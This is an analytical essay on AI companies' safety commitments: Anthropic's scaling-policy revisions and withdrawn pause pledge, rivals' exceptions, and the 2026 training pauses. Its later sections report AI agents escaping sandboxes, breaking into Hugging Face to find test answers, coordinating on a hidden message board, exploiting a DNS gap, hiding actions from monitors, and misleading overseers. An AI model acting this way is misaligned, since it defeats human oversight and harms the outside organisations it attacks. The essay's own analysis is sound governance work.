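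The $100 million in credits also looks larger than it is, because Anthropic sets the price at which it counts them. At $125 per million output tokens, the credits would buy 800 billion tokens. The same number would cost $20 million at Opus's price, and the computing presumably costs Anthropic even less. The political risk may have mattered more. Mint notes that the American government hoards flaws that others have not discovered for use against adversaries, and that Project Glasswing could make many of them useless by repairing them. Anthropic was already in a public fight with the Pentagon, and a company seeking only favourable attention had safer ways to get it.

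The two cases differ more clearly in how easily outsiders could check the claimed danger. OpenAI's partners could measure how convincing GPT-2's text was, but the harm OpenAI feared would occur in readers' minds, where it would mostly go unobserved. The claims about Mythos Preview leave much less room for dispute, because testers can see whether a program crashes on command. But in both cases the developer chose most of the people who saw the model early. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that such testers may seem at risk of losing their access if they publish unflattering results, and proposes that a neutral board choose them instead. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work of Project Glasswing, but it chose the partners itself in April.

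Rivals caught up quickly both times. More than five groups had reproduced GPT-2 within six months, and the Brown group published its version before OpenAI published the original. The interval for Mythos is harder to measure because nobody has run all the competing models through the same public test. By mid-June about 100 people had signed a letter saying, according to Signal/Noise, that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could do what had caused the alarm over Fable 5. By September OpenAI had classed its GPT-6 Astra as a critical cyber risk.

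Because Anthropic's lead is short, investors who took the April announcement as proof of a lasting advantage should give it much less weight. But maintainers of widely used programs should take its warning more seriously, because people whom Anthropic cannot vet will soon be able to carry out the attacks it described.

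## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its withdrawal

Six weeks before it withheld Mythos Preview, Anthropic withdrew a broader promise about future models. In September 2023 it had promised, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. The policy was the first safety framework from an AI company. A safety framework is a developer's public policy that ties the safeguards its models require to their measured capabilities. Eleven other companies have since adopted one, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research institute GovAI.

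### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophic" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

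Each level required containment measures, mostly security against theft, before Anthropic trained a model of that level, and deployment measures before anyone used it. Anthropic (2023) promised that if it could not comply in time, it would "pause the scaling" of its models, "delay the deployment of new models", or both. It defined scaling as any broad increase in capability, so it could not avoid the promise by using better algorithms instead of more computing power.

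The promise depended on tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic would run them every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. It aimed for the tests to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided the warning in one round could grow only fourfold before the next, so the company would catch it before it became dangerous.

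If a test gave a warning and the next level's containment measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too sensitive. If so, it could write a new test, amend the policy and resume. If the danger was real, it would not resume until the containment measures were in place. If a model had already passed the next level by mistake, the company would restrict access to it while senior staff decided whether to delete it.

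Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which its partners would keep the models they already had. The financial promise made the pledge more believable, since a company that would go bankrupt in a pause cannot credibly promise one. But outsiders had no way to check whether Anthropic had the money.

The 2023 text allowed few excuses based on what rivals did. In a footnote, Anthropic rejected the argument that a dangerous model was acceptable because other companies' models were dangerous too. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, described the policy as unilateral and the commitment to pause as "perhaps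 the most notable aspect" of it.

### How the conditions loosened

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect in October 2024, gave the company more ways to avoid a stop. If a model turned out to need level 3 safeguards that Anthropic did not yet have, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. The company had to withdraw or delete the model only if no such measures would work, which it expected to be rare. Anthropic still promised to pause training any equally capable or stronger model until level 3 security was in place.

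In 2024, a footnote on amendments widened the exception for rivals, which in 2023 had required something like a rogue state on the verge of causing a catastrophe, so that an ordinary competitor could be enough. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to admit how large the overall risk was and press the American government to regulate.

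Anthropic also reviewed how well it had kept to the first version, and it lists the lapses it found on a page that records the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, had run other rounds without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed the tests in one area to give the sixfold margin. It judged that none of this had made its models much less safe. Anthropic responded to two of these breaches by relaxing the rules it had broken. The new version extended the three-month interval to six months, because frequent deadlines had led to rushed testing, and dropped the fixed margin, because nobody could yet calculate one reliably.

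Smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level before training models of the level below. In May it exempted attacks by sophisticated insiders from the level 3 security standard and put its level 3 safeguards into operation. It gave reasons for each change in a public changelog. The May version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

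### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its level 3 safeguards. But security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model is now only one of its recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

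Two narrower promises to delay remain in an appendix. They apply to "highly capable" models, which the February text defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort but not necessarily a delay.

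Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, and delaying can itself erase that lead. If Anthropic were four months ahead but needed nine months to make a model safe, its rivals would catch up after about four months, and it could then proceed with less than half the work done. Anthropic would probably reply that waiting longer would only put a less careful company in front. Even so, the promise can't delay a model for longer than the lead lasts, and the rapid imitation of GPT-2 suggests that leads can be short.

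Anthropic replaced the pledge with more disclosure. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal model that poses significant additional risk. It will also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, though the goals are "not hard commitments". If it decides to proceed largely because rivals pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy, must approve the report. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

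Later versions have not restored the pledge. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic can pause whenever it sees fit, but did not commit it to doing so. Version 3.2 allowed the Trust to request outside reviews and to veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July, repeats that the company cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

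### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what every developer does, so one company's pause may not reduce it. If careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic withdrew the pledge because it expected this situation, which the policy says "has not yet arisen".

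In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds were much harder to apply than it had hoped. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But the tests don't show that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Stronger models exist by the time such trials finish. A company that paused on this evidence would struggle to persuade its rivals or a government to follow. Anthropic also said that American politics had turned against regulation, and that no single company could achieve the strictest security it might need. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

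Williams and Freund relay a further argument, that the pledge discouraged honest reporting. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. This is a drawback of tying hands in this way. The pledge was meant to make Anthropic's intentions believable, but it gave outsiders a reason to distrust its test results, because Anthropic ran the tests itself and would have to pause if they came out badly.

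The thresholds were no longer remote when Anthropic changed the policy. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, it had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its first threshold for automating AI research, but that crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing that threshold would have obliged the company to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals, an obligation that version 3.0 dropped. But Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, so the timing of the change is poor evidence that it was escaping an imminent pause.

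Critics answer that the pledge had value even if a pause was unlikely. Williams and Freund argue that it made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that an actual pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the danger serious. They expect less alarm from a report that admits to an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead. They also think a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for the regulation that would solve it, and they worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the added disclosure.

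People also dispute how firm the promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, describes the change as a move away from "implied" commitments to pause. The 2023 documents partly support this. Anthropic's announcement of the policy said that the scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". But the policy itself said "We commit to pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures", and did not mention emergencies or competitors alongside this commitment. Readers who took this as a firm promise read it correctly, although the same document let the board amend it.

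### Who could punish a breach

Anthropic's board had the most direct power to penalize the company for breaking its pledge, but it could also release the company from the pledge by approving amendments after consulting the Trust. Employees could resign or complain, customers could leave, investors could refuse money and governments could respond with regulation, but none of them had to consent to a change. Under version 3.0, Anthropic need not give advance notice of a change, since it may publish a new version on the day that version takes effect.

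Anthropic faced only mild visible consequences for withdrawing the pledge. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in the company's commitments and complained that it had let the pledge appear more binding than it was. Investors seem not to have minded, since the company later raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. But its revenue was growing so fast that nobody can isolate the effect of the policy change.

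The right to amend matters because a pledge to pause binds a developer only if breaking it and amending it would each be worse for the developer than pausing. Suppose a developer would lose 20 units by pausing and 30, in staff, customers and official goodwill, by breaking the pledge while it was in force. If those were its only choices, it would pause. But if it could amend the pledge beforehand and lose only 5, it would do that instead, even if the penalty for a breach were doubled to 60.

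On the same figures, the pledge could reveal little about Anthropic's intentions when Anthropic made it. A developer that never intended to pause would risk losing only 5 by signing, so it would sign whenever it expected to gain more than 5 in reputation. A sincere developer would sign too. The pledge could distinguish the two only if amending it brought a large loss, or if the audience later saw the developer make a substantial sacrifice to comply.

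Anthropic took some costly steps. It says the policy led it to develop classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also says the level 3 safeguards came at a reasonable cost. These are Anthropic's own assessments, but the safeguards exist. The pledge seems to have changed the company's behavior where compliance was affordable, and Anthropic withdrew it before compliance became very expensive.

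### Amending openly or breaking quietly

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 but became more favourable. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the pledge and paused when required, and by its own account fallen behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the pledge's exception for rivals, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

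Their argument is persuasive about what a company should do once it has decided not to pause. A regulator who believes in a pledge that the company has privately abandoned may delay a needed law. An open withdrawal corrects that belief, and Anthropic made its change before the pledge required a pause, when others still had time to respond.

But the argument doesn't make the original pledge any stronger. If audiences forgive every amendment that comes with a frank explanation, amending carries little penalty, and the next pledge will deserve less trust from the start. Anthropic could have kept more of the pledge's value by agreeing to a notice period, such as a year before any weakening took effect, or by requiring the Trust's consent instead of only consulting it. Either would have let Anthropic correct mistakes while making it harder to drop the promise just as it became burdensome.

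### Rivals as a reason to stop, or to carry on

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI had already promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

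Keeping this promise would be an enormous sacrifice for OpenAI, because it would give up the race when winning was worth most. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to winning. If it wanted to continue, it could always judge the rival's values inadequate, and outsiders could hardly prove that judgement insincere. The clause is therefore close to cheap talk, even if OpenAI meant it sincerely.

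Later frameworks mostly treat rivals' actions as a reason to continue development. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The table compares the clauses.

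| Clause | What a rival must do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Come close to AGI while being careful | OpenAI stops competing and helps |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Threaten imminent global catastrophe | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions substantially |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or be about to | Anthropic may lower its required safeguards |
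| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Be far behind, or have strong safeguards | Anthropic must delay until its own safeguards are good enough or, if it was ahead, until its lead is gone |

Each exception looks reasonable alone, but together they can release every developer from its pledge. Suppose three developers promise strong safeguards unless a rival does without them, and a fourth, which has promised nothing, releases a dangerous model. The first developer loosens its rules in response. The second can then cite two careless rivals, and once it loosens its rules too, the third can cite three. None has broken its promise, even though all of them may have preferred that everyone keep the safeguards.

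The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will release a dangerous model without safeguards. If a company has eleven rivals and each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that none does is about 57 per cent (0.95^11). The 5 per cent is invented, and rivals far from the frontier would not count, but a pledge that depends on everyone else is much weaker than any one company's own intentions. Anthropic's 2024 clause could apply even before a release, if a rival was "on track" to cross a threshold. Two developers that each suspected the other could therefore both have loosened their rules before either had done anything, much like Fearon's gunslingers.

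The argument that one more dangerous model adds little risk has a similar flaw. Suppose the first careless release creates 10 units of risk and each later one adds 2. Each of eleven followers can truthfully say that it adds little, yet together they add 22 units, more than twice the original risk. OpenAI's conditions slow this process by requiring its safeguards to stay above the rival's, but they don't stop it, because the least careful company still determines how far the others may lower their safeguards.

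Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them, but under version 3.0 it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if other developers do or if it is clearly ahead. If every developer adopted such a clause, all could keep their weaker safeguards while each waited for evidence that the others had strengthened theirs. To avoid this, one developer would have to strengthen its safeguards first, with no guarantee that others would follow, or all would have to do so together under rules that an outsider could enforce.

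### How well companies have kept their word

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines eight commitments that companies made to the Biden administration from July 2023, including outside testing and protection of model weights (a trained model's parameters). It uses a detailed scoring guide to grade 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was a little over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

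A zero on this scale means that a company disclosed nothing that earned a point. It may still have had good security, which companies have some reason to keep secret. But if nobody can see whether a company has kept a commitment, the public cannot punish a breach, so the commitment does little to constrain the company.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have reached only 52 per cent. Companies generally did not quantify the risk they would accept or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. Some had also weakened their frameworks without explaining why, so Anthropic's published changelogs compare favourably.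 The scores measure only what companies wrote, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework.

### Laws that turn a framework into a duty

Governments have begun to supply the outside enforcement that voluntary pledges lack. Anthropic counts this among its policy's successes, since laws in California and New York now draw on the idea of a published framework. California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, covers developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they may not make materially false statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

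These sums are small for the companies. Anthropic reported annualized revenue of $30 billion in April 2026, or $1 million about every 18 minutes. The larger penalty is probably the embarrassment of an official finding that a company broke its own safety rules, because customers and investors could not dismiss such a finding as easily as a critic's complaint.

The legal duty to comply also covers only what a developer chooses to write in its framework. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy is not automatically a breach of the law. In California, a developer may also change a framework it finds too demanding if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In the calculation above, the law raises the developer's loss from breaking the pledge above 30 but leaves its loss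 from amending the pledge close to 5, so a developer that stood to lose a lot by pausing would still amend it.

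## Training pauses and shelved releases in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training and testing after their models broke into other organisations' computers. An actual pause should be better evidence of restraint than a promise to pause, because the company has already given something up. How much better it is depends on what the company stopped and whether it would have stopped anyway for selfish reasons.

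### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, with their safeguards reduced for the tests. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune (2026), they escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which the company published on 26 August, added that the model mainly responsible was used only internally and was about as large as OpenAI's new public model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

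OpenAI could have acted sooner. In its technical report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises, OpenAI admits that staff missed several signs that models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. Safety experts told Fortune that the models might already have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development. If they were right, the pause that followed was an existing obligation rather than a new sacrifice.

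### What stopped and what continued

OpenAI described its summer pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Most of these pauses concerned reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Models often use tools and run code at this stage, which gives them a chance to attack something. The table also includes OpenAI's second pause, in September.

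| Company | What stopped | What continued | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Frontier models running in research clusters, if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet | Other research uses | Job by job, after review |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Other research and customer products | After two weeks |
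| OpenAI, summer | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models | Work on less capable models | 1 October |
| Anthropic, summer | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models, by outsiders and briefly by its own staff | Other evaluations | By 31 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Lower-risk environments | Mostly after several weeks, though some were still paused on 31 August |

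OpenAI did not announce a halt to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, in either of its summer posts. When it announced the two-week pause on 18 August, it described the pause in the past tense. The announcement therefore came too late to reassure anyone during the pause, and it committed the company to nothing further. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

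### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

OpenAI's second reason to slow down that summer was Astra, a model in development that had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

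By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. In expert-led tests the model had built a working attack on a hardened web browser and taken full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI also judged its new safeguards good enough for release. In a test of attempts to trick the models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, but at first gave its advanced cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers.

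This case complicates the previous section's argument that a binding framework discourages a company from admitting that its model is dangerous. OpenAI admitted it even though it had to slow down as a result. But after Hugging Face, a denial would have been hard to believe, and a "Critical" rating also signals to investors that the product is powerful. OpenAI chose and graded the tests itself, and only 25 days passed between its first warning and its finding that the safeguards were sufficient.

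Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed that OpenAI had dropped the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That is a safety problem, but few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a company with no interest in safety might have shelved the model too.

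### The September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent training on a search task without live internet access found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). In August OpenAI had announced a rule that staff should pause any activity that had likely breached a critical security boundary, unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If that rule covered this alert, the company broke it about a month after announcing it.

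OpenAI then extended the halt to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own systems to look for others. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, connects the decision with OpenAI's disclosure hours earlier, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. In one case they had found information on the Securities and Exchange Commission's site and, without being asked, posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI's report gives the DNS gap as the reason for the pause, but embarrassment over the government websites may have affected when the company announced it.

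The pause ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* takes its figure of 11 days from OpenAI, which evidently counted from 20 September, when it stopped a single training run. The wider halt came later and lasted about six days, if it began when the public heard of it.

### Anthropic's quieter pauses

On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after an outside evaluator left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic had started looking for such incidents only because of OpenAI's disclosure. The office of Rep. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, noted in a letter that the earliest incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Days after Anthropic's report, the UK AI Security Institute reported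 that Claude Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access, had also taken unauthorised actions. In a later review Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

In mid-August Anthropic published a 186-page report. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the report concluded that a pause on the company's most capable models would not be required if it followed the report's safeguards. Two weeks later the company disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic stopped only certain training exercises, not a model's whole development. Companies use "pause" for stopping anything from a few suspect exercises to all work on a frontier model, so readers can learn little from a headline about a pause until the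 company specifies what it stopped.

Some of Anthropic's larger sacrifices came before the incidents. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and reviewers found problems in more than a tenth of the environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. It did this in the spring, when its revenue was growing fastest and it was withholding Mythos Preview from the public.

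### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has published few figures. Its monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the inference (the running of a trained model) being monitored. Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the break-in had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, which is $15 million in a little over three hours. Unnamed sources quoted by Axios put its annual recurring revenue at close to $70 billion by 29 September.

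If both revenue figures are roughly right, OpenAI's sales grew quickly while it was pausing. The pauses could still reduce its later revenue, because products already on sale earned most of that money and a training pause delays the products that come after them. Outsiders cannot measure the delay, because OpenAI had given no clear release date for Astra before it announced the slowdown. A company that wants credit for a delay could publish its schedule beforehand, though a company that was bluffing could pad the schedule.

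Suppose a new model would add $10 billion a year to a developer's revenue. Delaying it by two weeks would cost the developer just under $400 million, or more if a rival released first and kept the customers. If investors valued the developer at $965 billion, as they did Anthropic earlier in the year, a 0.1% rise in its value would be worth more than twice as much. A developer that was bluffing would therefore have a financial reason to pause briefly if it expected the pause to reassure investors even that slightly.

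Both companies had such an audience in mind. They were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to persuade Wall Street that they were growing fast and governments that their models were acceptably safe. In July, members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A company facing such a bill has reason to show that it already stops when it should. President Trump, however, told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so a pause won OpenAI no obvious favour at the White House.

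The companies' decisions to stop activities that had just gone wrong are the weakest evidence of restraint. After its agents broke into another company, OpenAI risked lawsuits, lost customers and theft of its own secrets if it kept running similar agents in the same insecure systems, so a developer that cared only about money would also have stopped them. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's halted cyber evaluations, and perhaps to the restrictions on Astra, since OpenAI would share the blame for any large attack that used the model.

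OpenAI said it would not resume training the model in the September incident, even though the training already penalised the behaviour correctly. This decision is harder to explain by self-interest, because OpenAI could have closed the DNS gap and continued, and few outsiders would have known about the incident. The company therefore appears to have given up work it could have kept. But it has not said how large or far advanced the model was, and abandoning a small experiment would have lost it very little.

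Anthropic's changes in the spring are also better evidence than its pauses in the summer, because it gave up product development before any public incident and did not advertise this at the time. But as with the first Claude, outsiders learned of the sacrifice later, when the company had a reason to mention it, and they have only its account of the details. Better security also protects Anthropic's trade secrets, so even a company indifferent to public safety would have wanted some of it.

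### What outsiders could see

Nobody outside OpenAI can see whether a training run is under way, whereas customers notice when a model is not released and Astra's users can test which requests it refuses. OpenAI restarted its frontier training on 1 October but did not report this until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. During those three weeks, a rival or an official who relied on OpenAI's last public statement would have believed that training was still paused. OpenAI had promised to resume only when it was confident in its safeguards, so it broke no promise by resuming. However, outsiders have only OpenAI's word that the pause took place and that it has ended.

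After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked two outside organisations to analyse what had happened. They were METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, but METR (2026) thanked the company for sharing broader datasets and said that these had greatly strengthened the report. The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

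Nobody could have reconstructed that from outside, so the reviewers had substantial access. Their findings were also embarrassing for OpenAI, which makes it unlikely that the company steered the reviewers towards a flattering report. But the week they examined came before the two-week training pause, so their report cannot confirm that the pause took place. That week probably also didn't cover the warning signs that OpenAI missed weeks before the break-in, which the public knows about mainly from OpenAI's own report.

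On 22 October METR and Redwood published the results of a separate pilot review from earlier in the year, which bears on how safe it was to resume training. They found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

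The September pause left one piece of public evidence. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Brotli's maintainers have since published a record of the flaw and released corrected versions. This supports OpenAI's claim that it spent at least part of the pause testing its defences, but it is not evidence that training had stopped, because a company can test and train at the same time.

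### Models that stay inside the company

OpenAI's two escapes show why withholding a model from release is a poor measure of restraint. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in in July was for internal use only, and the agent that got through the DNS gap in September was still in training. Withholding a model from the public keeps it away from criminals, but the developer may still run it with fewer safeguards than a customer would get. The newsletter Transformer drew this lesson from the July break-in, before which OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that might have prevented the attack. OpenAI has also described an internal model built for long tasks that often looked for ways out of its sandbox when it hit an obstacle, whereas earlier models would have stopped and gone back to the user.

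Developers also use unreleased models for ordinary work. In August Anthropic described a "Model 2" that it had no plans to release but that its staff were using heavily, along with Mythos 5, for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell, from the lack of a release alone, whether the company considers a model dangerous or trained it as one of many experiments.

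The gap between public and internal models drew wider attention on 24 November, when Axios published a report based on more than two dozen unnamed sources. According to the summary in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some employees of both companies considered the newest internal models too dangerous to release. Some of these models had concealed their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. The models had been difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control during tests. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models, while others thought the problems could be fixed.

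Readers cannot check who these people are, how many of their colleagues disagree, or whether they have seen the tests themselves. Anonymity also means they risk less than a named critic would. But they were speaking against the interests of their employers, in which many of them probably own shares, and two dozen sources across two rival companies are harder to dismiss than one disgruntled employee. The companies' quoted replies did not deny the account. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Neither company committed to anything, since they said only "could" and "might". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds the concrete claim that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen its security.

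On the morning the report appeared, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time. One day's trading is not enough to establish why. But if investors now sell in response to bad news about unreleased models, a listed company has more reason to withhold it.

Developers also lose less by withholding a model if they can use it internally. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. Whether or not every proof holds up, a developer can gain prestige, research and better training data from a model it never sells. In the earlier example of a bluffing laboratory, withholding an ordinary model cost 5 in lost revenue.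 If internal use recovers 3 of that, the cost falls to 2, and the chance of exposure needed to deter the bluff doubles from 15 to 30 per cent. Similarly, OpenAI gave up less by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra if the underlying model still serves its researchers or becomes the base of a later product, and if customers meanwhile buy another of its models.

A rival that assumes a missing release means a slowdown could be badly wrong, because the developer can still use the withheld model to write code and generate data, which can speed up work on the next one. OpenAI's September pause restricted internal use more directly than any other measure either company reported in 2026, because it covered both the training of the most capable models and their use of tools. It lasted at most 11 days.

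## Offers to slow down if rivals do

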